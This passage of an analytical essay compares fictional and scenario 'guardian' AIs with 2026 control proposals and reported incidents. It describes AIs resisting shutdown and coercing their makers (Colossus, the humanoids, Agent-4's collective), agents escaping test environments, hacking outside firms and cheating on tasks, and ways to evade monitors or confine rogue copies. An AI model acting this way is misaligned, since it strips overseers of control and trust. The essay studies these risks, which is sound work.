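One reader answered that the Culture's Minds might need humans for economic reasons, because two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. Another reader showed that the Minds could still produce more without humans. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, so someone who cared only about output would use the human's share of matter and energy to build a second Mind. The Culture's humans are therefore safe only because the Minds like having them around.

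The reader who made the argument about trade also thought that humans need the Minds for protection, because some people will always want glory through conquest and such people have brought down every human civilisation that has collapsed. Defenders of guardians can add that danger is a poor source of meaning. Hardly anybody wants smallpox back, even though it gave doctors many chances to be heroic. A guardian that dealt only with rare catastrophes would leave people most of what they now do for themselves.

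Yudkowsky could accept much of this, since he didn't oppose every kind of guardian. He wanted the first superintelligence to have no experiences, so that it would be a powerful process instead of a superior person. Humans could then grow more intelligent at a pace that was good for them, and decide later whether to create new Minds. A commenter pointed out that at least one of six billion people would want to become a Mind immediately and would then overshadow everyone else. To prevent this, the machine would have to make a large decision on that person's behalf, holding them back because others weren't ready.

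### Two machines that followed instructions

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) is about people who have nothing left to do. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small American town and take over its work. Their Prime Directive is "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Sledge, their inventor, gave them this rule after his earlier discoveries led to a war on his home planet.

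The humanoids won't let people drive, play rough sports or use sharp tools, because people could get hurt. They also count unhappiness as harm, so they use drugs or brain surgery on anyone who stays unhappy. When Sledge tries to destroy the central machine that controls them, they stop him and operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful and thinks he only imagined inventing them. Underhill, the main character, who sells robots, insists he is perfectly happy because he is afraid of the same operation.

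The instruction to "guard men from harm" goes wrong because it sets no minimum for how serious a harm has to be, and in practice it takes priority over the instruction to obey. The machines therefore give people anything they ask for unless it involves a risk.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the American government gives a computer called Colossus control of its nuclear missiles so that nobody can start a war through panic or anger. Its designers seal it off to keep anyone from tampering with it. Colossus soon detects a similar Soviet machine called Guardian, and the two begin to exchange information. When the governments cut the connection, the machines use their missiles to make them restore it. The machines then take control of the world and promise an end to war.

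Colossus carries out its task of keeping the peace, but its instructions don't require it to leave people in charge. Anyone who could switch it off would be a threat to the peace, so it has a reason to rule over everyone, including its makers.

Making the guardians corrigible would matter more than fixing their instructions, which a defender could blame for what went wrong. Limiting the humanoids to preventing catastrophes would give people back their cars and kitchen knives, but Colossus already had a task about that narrow and still took over. Both sets of inventors had decided against corrigibility. Sledge feared that selfish people would turn the humanoids into weapons, and the designers of Colossus feared sabotage. They had a point, because a usurper with the president's codes could switch off any guardian that the president could. But protecting a guardian from its enemies also tends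 to stop its owners from correcting it or switching it off.

### A suspiciously contented population

Underhill at least knows that he has lost something. The Culture's citizens are mostly content, which some readers of the novels find suspicious. These readers point out that most of the books follow people who share the Culture's outlook, so they judge the society by how its people behave rather than by its opinion of itself.

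The Culture's citizens are strangely alike. There are trillions of them, descended from several humanoid species, so they should vary far more than people on Earth do. Yet Gurgeh stands out merely for being competitive and not very interested in other people, and he still shares nearly all the Culture's values. When the Culture needs somebody really ruthless, it hires an outsider. It has odd subcultures and even cults, but none that could threaten its stability.

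The birth rate is even harder to explain. Anyone in the Culture could grow an army of clones, raise them in isolation and teach them to do the same. The descendants of just a few such people would eventually outnumber everyone else, but most families have about enough children to replace themselves. The suspicious readers conclude that something prevents this runaway growth. The Minds might use very subtle propaganda, or they might have altered people's genes so that hardly anybody wants to reproduce this way. The Culture openly designs the personalities of its drones, the smaller AIs that live among its people, so altering human desires genetically wouldn't be much of a departure.

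The same readers suspect that the Minds themselves are under control. *Excession* mentions that a Mind occasionally drifts so far from the Culture's values that the others destroy it. The Minds evidently can't, or won't, inspect one another closely enough to catch the problem earlier. New Minds may therefore behave well partly because they know they would lose a fight. If so, the Culture is an example of value lock-in, in which one set of values holds power and can no longer be displaced. Lock-in might also explain some of the Culture's odder habits, such as refusing to Sublime long after it became able to.

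The obvious weakness of this evidence is that Banks may not have thought about clone armies. A novelist leaves out most of what trillions of people would do, so a gap in the plot isn't a sign of a conspiracy within it. But the gap still matters to anyone who wants to build a society like the Culture. If people could have as many children as they liked and teach them anything, some group would eventually set out to outnumber everyone else. A guardian would have to stop that group or let it win, and Banks doesn't show his Minds doing either.

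Other readers accept that the Minds manage people. One argues that some lock-in is necessary, because a society that let people found a cult of exterminators might not last long. Even "live and let live" is a value that many people reject. This reader also sees the genetic removal of sociopathy as a cure, since the condition usually makes life worse for everyone. The reader would rather leave big decisions to the Minds, just as they would let a chess program play for them if their life depended on beating Garry Kasparov. The comparison works better for winning a war, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, than for deciding what people should want, where no choice is simply the best one.

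The Minds also let citizens decide when to die. A critic of the novels sees a failure of the whole civilisation in the fact that people with such medicine give up after a few centuries, and thinks the Culture should at least press them to store a copy of their minds. Someone else replies that the Culture has to trust people who say they have had enough, because it regards their minds as inviolable. If the Minds edited people whenever they disapproved of a choice, they would presumably have prevented this one.

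John C. Wright's Golden Age novels describe machines that manage people much less. His Sophotechs prevent direct violence but let people do anything they like to themselves, including removing their own capacity for pity. One character starves because he has used all his computing power on the delusion that he is someone else. The Sophotechs are themselves locked into a rule against using force directly, which they get round by using a soldier who long ago gave up his rights. In the end they create whole civilisations of his copies as decoys, and an enemy tortures and kills the copies.

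### An emergency that never ends

The Culture also manages people who never joined it. In *Why the Culture Wins* (2017), the philosopher Joseph Heath argues that this is how it reproduces. Societies used to compete mainly through their institutions. Rome's culture, for example, spread because its empire worked. But once technology has solved the practical problems of living together, every society works about equally well, and the most contagious culture spreads furthest. Heath compares such a culture to a chain letter, which people pass on whether or not it benefits them.

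The Culture attracts people with pleasure and freedom, but Heath thinks Contact matters more. Contact tries to make sure that the good side, meaning whichever one shares the Culture's values, wins on every world it finds. For example, it works against "carbon fascists", who think that only human experience has value in itself. People in the Culture see this as justice, but to outsiders the Culture seems to be turning every society into a copy of itself. A politician in *Use of Weapons* suspects that the Culture wants machines in charge of every civilisation, and says that fewer people want that.

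According to Heath, the citizens need this work because everything else in their lives is optional, and a hobby can't give life meaning. He uses this to explain why such a pleasure-loving society never gave up the Idiran War, which caused 851.4 billion casualties. Losing would have destroyed the belief that gave the Culture its purpose, and the same was true for the Idirans. He concludes that the Culture isn't so different from *Star Trek*'s Borg, who absorb every species they meet, except that Banks gets readers to sympathise with the Culture.

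A commenter objected that the comparison would fit any society, since all societies, including the Idirans', try to pass on their way of life. This is a good reply to the charge that the Culture is unusual, but the societies that Contact changes still can't resist a civilisation so much stronger than theirs. Any guardian with broad aims poses the same problem, since it decides for itself which ways of life are dangerous and will find its own values the least threatening.

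*The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) is more about how Banks's Culture novels affect the present. Several leaders of AI companies admire the novels. Elon Musk has described himself as the kind of utopian anarchist that Banks wrote about, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called the Culture the best picture of a future with human-level AI. Boucher and McAvan find this odd, since Banks was a socialist who hated the super-rich. They think Special Circumstances is part of the attraction.

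Special Circumstances breaks the Culture's principles to defend them. Boucher and McAvan connect this with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that the real ruler of a state is whoever can declare an emergency and suspend the normal rules. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring universal abundance can use the same reasoning today to justify mass unemployment and authoritarian government as regrettable but temporary steps towards a society that won't need them. This reasoning depends only on the promise of abundance, so it can excuse the harm even if the abundance never arrives.

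The evidence for a direct influence is thin. Boucher and McAvan show that powerful people like the books, but not that the books changed any of those people's decisions, and they acknowledge that fiction doesn't strictly determine what its readers do. They are also inconsistent about who is to blame. In their summary they accuse the novels of justifying authoritarian politics, but in the body of the article they mostly blame readers who miss the irony. *Excession* supports the second view. A group of Minds tricks a cruel species called the Affront into a war so that the Culture has an excuse to defeat it. The far more powerful visitor could treat the Culture the same way, but it judges that the Culture isn't ready to meet the visitor's makers and leaves.

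The argument's warning about guardians, though, is stronger than its evidence about billionaires. Democracies have emergency powers too, but courts can review them and parliaments can end them once the war or epidemic is over. The emergency that justifies Special Circumstances never ends because there is always another unfriendly civilisation. The same would be true of a guardian against catastrophic technology, since people can't unlearn how to make a plague and the danger would still exist in a thousand years. Defenders can answer by limiting the guardian to a short list of permitted actions, with no exceptions, but like Tegmark's gatekeeper, it would then be helpless against any danger its makers left out.

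### Keeping people in charge

Some opponents would avoid all these problems by not building the guardian. The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes this case in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He objects to any AI that combines great autonomy, broad generality and intelligence at or above that of the best humans. He would still allow powerful "Tool AI" for medicine or science, as long as it didn't combine all three.

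Aguirre argues that a superintelligence would absorb power instead of granting it to its owners. He describes a chief executive whose employees all work a hundred times faster than he does. The executive can't follow their work, and soon he is only approving their suggestions. People who always got good advice would stop making their own decisions, which would have the same effect as a coup, only more slowly. Aguirre thinks the gap between people and a superintelligence would be more like that between a fern and General Motors. The company's rules might require it to do what the fern wants, but the fern couldn't make it comply.

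He extends the comparison to plans in which each AI aligns the next, as in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*. Suppose the fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The first-grader writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the head of General Motors. The company will then care for the fern about as much as its managers and shareholders happen to care about children and ferns. The comparison is a little unfair to *AI 2027*, in which each AI examines the next one's thinking instead of only leaving it instructions, but both chains depend on every link caring about the first one.

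Defenders can reply that people don't need to control a guardian that treats them well. Aguirre accepts that a world of powerful, uncontrolled AIs might be a good place for humans to live, but he says it wouldn't be their world. This disagreement is largely about values. Someone who mainly wants to be safe and have their needs met may accept a kind ruler, while Aguirre would still consider having one a loss.

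He thinks good AIs might be able to contain rogue ones, but only if people gave them huge authority, which would be another way of losing control. He wants governments to put hard limits on the computing power that anyone can use to train or run an AI. China and the United States would first have to decide, each for its own reasons, that superintelligence isn't in its interest, and then make a treaty with other countries. The chips would help to enforce the treaty. They could be made to connect only to chips on an approved list, and to stop working unless they regularly received a new licence. Several parties could hold the keys, so that no government or company could issue a licence alone.

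Some leaders who are still building advanced AI have also begun to call for human control. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but AI companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. This concern applies to most of the guardians in fiction.

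Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. The education writer Stephen Downes (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. His criticism is too harsh on the principle but fair to the details so far. OpenAI did pause work on its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and says it lost ground to its competitors as a result.

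On the same day, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four "guardrails" he wants in an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks, independent experts should check their work, and the public should be confident that AI is a force for good. No one can currently guarantee that AI will do what people want. Britain's own AI Security Institute sees no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

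The three proposals would handle the dangers that guardians are meant to stop in quite different ways.

| Threat | Aguirre | OpenAI | Prime Minister's Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence | Limit computing power so that nobody can build one | Allow each advance only after developers demonstrate safeguards | Require oversight, outside checks and a way for people to step in |
| Stolen AI | Use chips that need a licence to keep running | Loosen limits only as security improves, with no stated plan for a theft | Keep AI away from "bad actors" and strengthen cyber defences |
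| Weapons made with AI's help | Regulate the riskiest models and use safer AI tools for defence | Use AI for defence, including against cyberattacks | Test advanced AI and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours |

Aguirre has the most complete answer to misaligned superintelligence, because no superintelligence would be built. He admits that his limits would get harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improved, a problem Plan A shares. Altman and Brockman's limits would bind only the companies that accepted them, not a thief or a hostile government. The British plan, the most ordinary of the three, would help a hospital or a ministry survive an attack. Part of it is funded, including through £500 million in the latest budget for AI testing, AI-powered defences and the protection of public services. But it has no way to stop a superintelligence that is already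 loose.

Goertzel's argument still applies to all three, because people would have to keep watch over a growing number of dangerous technologies without help from a machine smarter than they are. Aguirre doesn't rule out such a machine forever. He thinks humanity might one day choose to build AIs that are more like wise benefactors than tools, if it understands them well enough and makes the decision as a whole.

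## What happens to stolen and misaligned AI

Any plan for living with powerful AI, with or without a guardian, must cover what to do once a dangerous AI exists. The responses in novels and scenarios fall into five groups: prevention, repair, confinement or exile, bargaining, and destruction. Most of these suit an AI with bad goals but work much less well on a stolen AI, which may be dangerous only because of who controls it.

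### A thief with one chance

*AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a theft in unusual detail. OpenBrain's security can keep out most criminals but not a determined government. About 5 per cent of its staff work on security, and they mostly can't adopt rules that would slow down research. Chinese intelligence expects to get only one chance at the weights, because OpenBrain will notice the theft and tighten its defences. It has to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, which OpenBrain might by then protect too well.

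In "AI 2027", China waits until February 2027 to steal a model, and takes Agent-2 in the same month that the American government asks OpenBrain for better security. A thief who can choose when to strike has good reason to do so just before defences improve, so a planned security upgrade may bring the theft forward.

An older AI that monitors OpenBrain's network notices the transfer, but nobody gets the weights back. The President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage. By then, 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is at one heavily guarded site with no outside connections. These precautions protect the stolen copy of Agent-2, and similar ones could have prevented the theft. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

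China gains less than it might have. DeepCent has Agent-2 running efficiently within about a month, but it has much less computing power than OpenBrain, and in August it still does research at only half OpenBrain's speed. OpenBrain also closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying its next model would take more than three months. This protects the weights but not the ideas behind them, many of which are simple enough for an employee to explain in conversation. One spy keeps passing these ideas to Beijing until the government wiretaps the staff.

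Tegmark's gatekeeper would prevent such races by stopping anyone from building a second superintelligence. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), physics prevents them in part of the galaxy. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where people can think but true AI can't exist, so nobody there can build a dangerous superintelligence or a guardian. Further out is the Beyond, where AI works, and past that is the Transcend, where superintelligent beings called Powers live. Humans from the Beyond visit the edge of the Transcend to study a newly discovered archive, and wake a hostile superintelligence called the Blight.

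### Redesign, a smaller role or exile

Banks admits that the Culture's way of making AIs produces a few with personality problems. Such an AI can cooperate in its own redesign, accept a more limited role, or go into exile under constraints.

A faulty AI can be given a limited role that suits its fault. A warship in *Surface Detail* (2010) is slightly psychotic, which matters less in a warship than it would in a Hub that looks after billions of people. In *The Player of Games*, the drone Mawhrin-Skel says Special Circumstances found it psychologically unsuitable and gave it a choice between having its personality altered and being discharged without its weapons. The story is probably a lie, since the drone turns out to have been working for Special Circumstances all along, but Gurgeh believes it, so presumably the Culture does make such offers.

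Exile is harder to make sense of. People who leave the Culture give up its technology, but a Mind can't, because it is part of that technology. Contact would have to weaken an exiled Mind, watch it forever or trust it. In *Excession* (1996), the General Systems Vehicle Sleeper Service has nominally left the Culture and seems to be a harmless eccentric, but it has secretly built 80,000 warships. It uses them to try to protect the Culture, though nobody who let it leave could have counted on that.

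Banks's novels use the term "hegemonising swarms" for self-copying machines, also known as Von Neumann machines, that try to turn everything they reach into more of themselves. Banks thinks one would appear in the galaxy every now and then, probably by accident, and wouldn't last long against beings with broader minds, who would only want to "alter the Von Neumann machine's software a bit and make friends".

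*Surface Detail*, published sixteen years after the essay, presents swarms as a more serious threat. Contact now has a specialised service, Restoria, for containing swarms and ending the threat from them, and it has an outbreak to fight. The novel is probably the better guide, because there might be time for a friendly repair while a swarm is still small, but not once it is consuming a solar system.

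The Culture also uses "hegemonising swarm" as an insult for living societies bent on conquest. Altering the minds of a whole people "a bit" would be brainwashing, even though doing the same to a machine's software sounds harmless. The Blight brainwashes the populations it captures, and it could presumably describe the result as an improvement.

### An AI that has no wish to escape

When American officials in *AI 2027* start planning for a rogue AI, they imagine one that escapes, and they agree on an emergency shutdown for any data centre where something suspicious happens. But Agent-4, which arrives a month later, has no reason to escape, so an alarm that responds to escapes would miss it. As long as Agent-4 looks aligned, OpenBrain will keep giving it more responsibility and will let it design its own successor, which is worth far more to it than a few hacked servers.

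OpenBrain confines Agent-4 by cutting off the copies' shared memory. The half a million copies then have to write to one another in English, and weaker AIs read every message to help the researchers look for lies. This works because all the copies are on OpenBrain's own machines. In the 2026 variant of the scenario, hackers already have a copy, so restricting OpenBrain's copies no longer solves the problem.

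Nobody can confine a stolen AI in this way, because the thief controls the computers. The owner can still try to limit the thief's access to chips, which at least slows down what the AI can do.

### Bargaining with the AI or with the thief

People can bargain with a misaligned AI because it has goals of its own. DeepCent-2, for example, gives up most of its interest in Earth in exchange for a share of space. A stolen AI that still works as designed may have no such goals, so its owners would have to bargain with the thief.

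A rogue AI may also get a better offer from someone else. In *AI 2027*, defence officials worry less about what a rogue AI could do alone than about what it could do with one of America's enemies. The AI Futures Project compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, allied with rival cities and came back to destroy it. An escaped AI could offer a weak country military help in return for protection, and the country might accept even if it didn't fully trust the AI.

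In the novel *Surface Detail*, some societies run artificial Hells where they torture copies of dead people's minds, and other societies want to abolish the Hells. The two sides agree to settle the dispute with a simulated war. The Culture, which hates the Hells, stays out of the war and promises to accept the result. After several decades, some commanders try to cheat by hacking the simulation, and when that fails, they move the war into the real world.

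Bargains like this tend to last only as long as both sides expect to do reasonably well out of them. A guardian could enforce one only if it were stronger than either side and had no strong preference about which side won. The Culture is strong enough, but it cares too much about who wins.

### Killing the Blight

The Blight spreads by taking over civilisations and seizing their archives. It also kills Old One, a Power that has been trying to learn about it. A rumour that humans are spreading the Blight travels across the galaxy's communication network, and fanatics who believe it destroy Sjandra Kei, the largest human civilisation in the Beyond. Fear of a rogue superintelligence can therefore do great harm by itself, especially when people can't tell who is under its control.

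The researchers who woke the Blight had help from two similar minds, and one of their ships escaped with a weapon called the Countermeasure. Pham Nuwen, a man Old One rebuilt as its agent, sets it off. It pushes the Slow Zone outwards by thousands of light years, and the Blight cannot exist inside it. It also ruins thousands of civilisations that depended on the technology of the Beyond, and trillions of people die.

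Pham's best defence is that the Blight would otherwise have kept conquering, perhaps until nobody was left who could resist it. If so, waiting would have increased the number of victims. But Pham has no time to check this with anyone else. He relies on information that Old One put into his head as it died, and most of the people he kills never learn that there was a choice.

The Countermeasure destroys good AIs along with the bad one. A government that shut down every data centre to stop one rogue AI would do something similar on a smaller scale, and by then hospitals and power grids might depend on those data centres. A guardian that could destroy only its target would save a great many lives, which is a good reason to prepare narrower responses.

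The main cases compare as follows.

| World | Threat | Response | Who decides | Left unsaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Culture (1994 essay) | An AI with a faulty personality | Repair, a smaller role or exile | The AI, from a short list | What happens if it refuses everything on the list |
| The Culture (1994 essay) | Self-copying machines | Repair | The Culture | Whether the machines have any say |
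| *Surface Detail* | A hegemonising swarm | Confinement and destruction | Restoria | When to repair a swarm and when to destroy it |
| *Excession* | Minds plotting a war, and stolen warships | Resistance by other Minds | Minds on both sides | What ordinary citizens could have done |
| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | The Blight | Destruction | Pham, on a dead Power's information | How the people at risk could have had a say |
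| *AI 2027* | Stolen Agent-2 | Cyberattacks, then prevention of further thefts | The President and OpenBrain | How to recover or disable the copy |
| *AI 2027*, hopeful ending | Misaligned Agent-4 | Confinement, then shutdown | OpenBrain's leaders | What they owe Agent-4, if anything |
| *AI 2027*, hopeful ending | Misaligned DeepCent-2 | Bargaining | Safer-4 and the White House | Who speaks for the people it betrays |

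### When somebody steals the guardian

*Excession* is unusual because some of the guardians want their own side to be robbed. The Culture stores spare warships inside asteroids. The Affront get into one of these stores by deceit, take the ships and use them to lay claim to the mysterious visitor. Minds who wanted an excuse for war had encouraged the Affront, and security is not much use when some of those in charge of it want the theft to succeed.

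The Culture's warships ought to be difficult to steal, because Banks makes all its starships sentient. A thief has to overpower a ship's Mind or mislead it. Misleading it is more worrying, because a warship whose values haven't changed can do as much damage as a traitor if it mistakenly believes it is defending the Culture.

A thief who copied a guardian's weights would leave the original in place, so its owners might not notice the theft. The thief could test plans against the copy in private, discard any the copy detected, and use a successful one on the original. A guardian that never changed would be especially vulnerable to this. The Culture's Minds are less vulnerable because they keep rewriting themselves, so an old copy would gradually become a less accurate guide to the original. But a guardian that rewrites itself is also harder for people to check.

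None of the main guardians in these stories faces this kind of theft. But a guardian's builders would have to expect it, because the guardian would be the most valuable thing in the world to steal.

### A loyal AI with a new owner

OpenBrain's written principles for Agent-1 include assisting the user and not breaking the law. Even a model that followed them perfectly would have trouble if it were stolen, because the thief would be the user and could lie to it about everything else.

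Some of the safety that people credit to the model's good behaviour comes from the company's control over its servers. Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model that OpenBrain releases in July 2027, reliably refuses to help terrorists while it runs on the company's machines. Outside testers who retrain it find that it could help amateurs design a biological weapon. The government thinks that terrorists who obtained the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. They would need far less computing power than DeepCent has.

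Designers could try to build an AI that works only for the people entitled to use it. But an AI on a thief's computer sees only what the thief shows it, which could include forged evidence of who is in charge. A very suspicious AI might refuse to work even for its rightful owners after a merger or an election changed who controlled it. A lock built into the chips would help because it wouldn't depend on the AI's judgement, but it would protect only against thieves who had to use those chips.

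Vinge's Skroderiders, a species of plant-like traders, illustrate a related problem. Two of them, Blueshell and Greenstalk, are carrying the heroes on their ship when everyone learns that the Blight can take control of any Skroderider. The humans stop trusting them, although Blueshell has done nothing wrong and later dies rescuing a human child. Copies of an AI model also share the same weaknesses. If thieves found a way to turn one copy of a guardian against its owners, the owners would have reason to doubt every other copy, even those that had behaved perfectly, and might have to switch off their whole defence just when they needed it.

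### Copies out of reach

Repair and destruction have to reach every copy, or nearly every one. Suppose a swarm doubles every day, and a repair works on 999 machines out of 1,000. The swarm will be back to its old size in about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the survivors by 1,024. If the repair missed only one machine in a million, recovery would take about twenty days. A guardian would have to repeat the treatment faster than the swarm could recover, and even that could fail if the survivors were the machines best able to resist it.

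An AI model needs computers to run on, so it can't grow as freely as an imaginary swarm. But in the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive on its own if it escaped, by breaking into other servers, copying itself and avoiding detection. The project notes that this shows only what Agent-2 could do, not what it would want to do, and doubts how well the model would manage over the following weeks.

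A copy of an AI doesn't have to run at all. Somebody could keep the weights on a disk for thirty years, using no electricity and giving inspectors nothing to detect, until an ordinary computer was fast enough to run them. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, the Blight came out of an archive in much the same way. So a guardian could never be sure it had got rid of an AI for good.

An AI that was dangerous in 2027 could be easy to defeat in 2057 if the guardian had kept improving. This works for hacking, where defenders can fix weaknesses in the meantime. It is less reassuring for biological weapons. Human bodies won't have changed much, so an old model that can design a plague may still be able to kill people before anyone notices. A guardian that relied on becoming more capable than its enemies would also need good medical defences.

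### Repair against an AI's will

The choice in Banks's essay is generous, but he doesn't say what happens to an AI that rejects all three options. Redesigning a dangerous AI against its will could come close to what the Culture counts as murder if the fault were deep enough. Human murderers get better terms, because they can refuse treatment and keep their personalities, with a slap-drone to watch them. A rogue Mind would need another Mind to watch it, but that might still be kinder than forcing a redesign on it.

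The argument for forced repair is that the alternative may be worse for both the AI and everyone it threatens. Most people would accept forced repair for a swarm of simple machines with nothing resembling experience, but they might hesitate if an AI could explain why it valued the trait its guardians wanted to remove. If the guardians were wrong to see that trait as a fault, the repair would also destroy the best evidence of their mistake.

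The morality of shutting down Agent-4 is less clear than it looks. Its individual copies don't mind shutdown, because it is a routine part of their work, but the collective tries to preserve itself. OpenBrain also has frozen versions from earlier weeks, which researchers run and question separately. Depending on whether Agent-4 is the copies, the collective or the saved file, OpenBrain may have killed it, stored it or held it for interrogation. The AI Futures Project says that whether its AIs are sentient doesn't matter for the story. That is true of the plot, but sentience would matter a great deal to what OpenBrain owed Agent-4.

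A theft can also harm the AI itself. About 70 per cent of the Hells in *Surface Detail* are on the estate of a rich man, Veppers, whom other societies pay to run them. The people inside are copies who suffer where almost nobody can see them. A sentient AI in a thief's hands could be just as isolated. A guardian that destroyed every stolen copy would protect the public, but it would punish the victims of the theft.

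### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into systems at another company, Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had hacked outside organisations.

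OpenAI's agents found their own way onto the internet. But Anthropic's already had access because of a misunderstanding with the firm helping to run the tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, so Claude treated real organisations' systems as part of the exercise.

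Nobody had stolen Claude, and it was roughly following its instructions, but those instructions were wrong about the world. A thief could deliberately deceive a loyal AI in the same way, and these cases suggest that doing so might not be very difficult. More caution from the model might have helped, and a correct description of where it was would have helped too.

Even experts may find it hard to tell a mistaken AI from a defiant one. Britain's AI Security Institute reported more cases of models hacking during its own tests. Its researchers had deliberately given the models internet access. They had also turned off some safeguards and hadn't told the models to stay offline. They weren't sure when an agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking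 during testing* (2026). A mistaken agent may only need better information, while one that knew what it was doing may need retraining or confinement.

Detection was much slower in reality than in fiction. In *AI 2027*, a monitoring system catches the theft of Agent-2 as it happens. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that the real attacks went unnoticed at first. Anthropic found the attacks by its own models by searching old records after OpenAI's announcement. Other companies may have similar records that nobody has searched.

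Disclosure was also incomplete at first, and Anthropic didn't name the three organisations. Both companies later published fuller reports, which ITPro says showed that the incidents had gone further than first reported. The companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that had left the agents with online access, and on difficult or even impossible tasks that led the agents to cheat. They deserve credit for publishing this, but outsiders still depended heavily on the companies to investigate themselves, and the Culture's citizens are in much the same position when a Mind goes wrong.

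The remedies have mostly been preventive. Experts told Michigan Public that advanced models need rigorous testing environments and that everyone else needs stronger defences against AI hackers. Members of the US Congress demanded testimony and stricter oversight, according to the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026).

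## Whether a guardian can be relied on

After their AI agents broke into other organisations in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could search old records, fix their mistakes and test again. People who gave a guardian power over the whole world might not get a second attempt, so they would need good reasons to trust it beforehand.

A reliable guardian needs good goals, which here means wanting people to be safe in a sense they would recognise. It also needs sound judgement of threats, so that it stops dangerous projects and leaves the rest alone. It has to keep its goals and judgement stable as it learns and rewrites itself, and resist capture by anyone who wants to use its power for private ends.

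A guardian that lacks only one of these can still do enormous harm. The Minds that set off the Chelgrian civil war meant well but misjudged the consequences. Colossus correctly saw that its makers might switch it off, but its goals gave it no reason to let them. Higher intelligence should improve a guardian's judgement and make it harder to fool, but it would also make a misaligned guardian more dangerous.

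### What the imagined futures take for granted

The imagined futures differ in which of these qualities they give reasons for.

| Guardian | Good goals | Sound judgement | Stability | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector god (Tegmark) | Assumption | Assumption | Assumption | Assumption |
| Extrapolating AI (Yudkowsky, 2004) | Argument: it acts on what wiser people would want | Assumption | Mostly assumption, as the easier problem | Partial argument: programmers don't choose its values |
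| AI Nanny (Goertzel) | Mostly assumption: a list of seven goals | Assumption | Argument: fixed goals and slow self-change | Partial argument: an open, international project |
| The Culture's Minds (Banks) | Argument: they inherit their makers' values | The stories test it, and it sometimes fails | Partial argument: other Minds destroy those that drift too far | Argument: each Mind writes its own operating system |
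| Consensus-1 (*AI 2027*, hopeful ending) | Argument: each AI in a chain checks the next | Assumption | Argument: the treaty outranks retraining | Argument: joint design and special chips |
| The AIs of Plan A | Argument: people study them for years first | Assumption | Assumption after the handover | Argument: audits, then refusal to help with coups |

Writers give the most attention to a guardian's goals and the least to its judgement. Banks is the exception, and the judgement he describes is often bad. Very rare threats are hard to judge even for a very accurate system, but other writers may expect superintelligence to bring good judgement automatically.

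Stability and resistance to capture are only worth having once people have good evidence about a guardian's goals. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, Consensus-1's resistance to retraining protects the peace, but in the other ending it would protect a machine that is planning to kill everyone. The Nanny's position is also weaker than it appears in the table if Muehlhauser and Salamon are right that making one safe would require solving most of the problems of Friendly AI.

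### A thousand false alarms

Judgement is difficult because when dangerous projects are rare, even an accurate guardian can stop far more harmless projects than dangerous ones. Suppose a guardian watches 10 million research projects a year, 10 of which would end in catastrophe. It catches 99.9 per cent of the catastrophic projects and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the others. In most years it stops all 10 dangerous projects, but it also stops about 1,000 harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the projects it stops are harmless.

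This guardian is careful enough to be right about 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless projects, but harmless projects outnumber dangerous ones by a million to one. For even half of its interventions to be correct, its false alarms would have to fall a hundredfold, to one for every million harmless projects.

It would also miss one catastrophic project every hundred years on average. That would be a good record for a police force, but a permanent guardian faces weapons that need to work only once. It could miss fewer projects by acting on weaker evidence, but it would then raise more false alarms.

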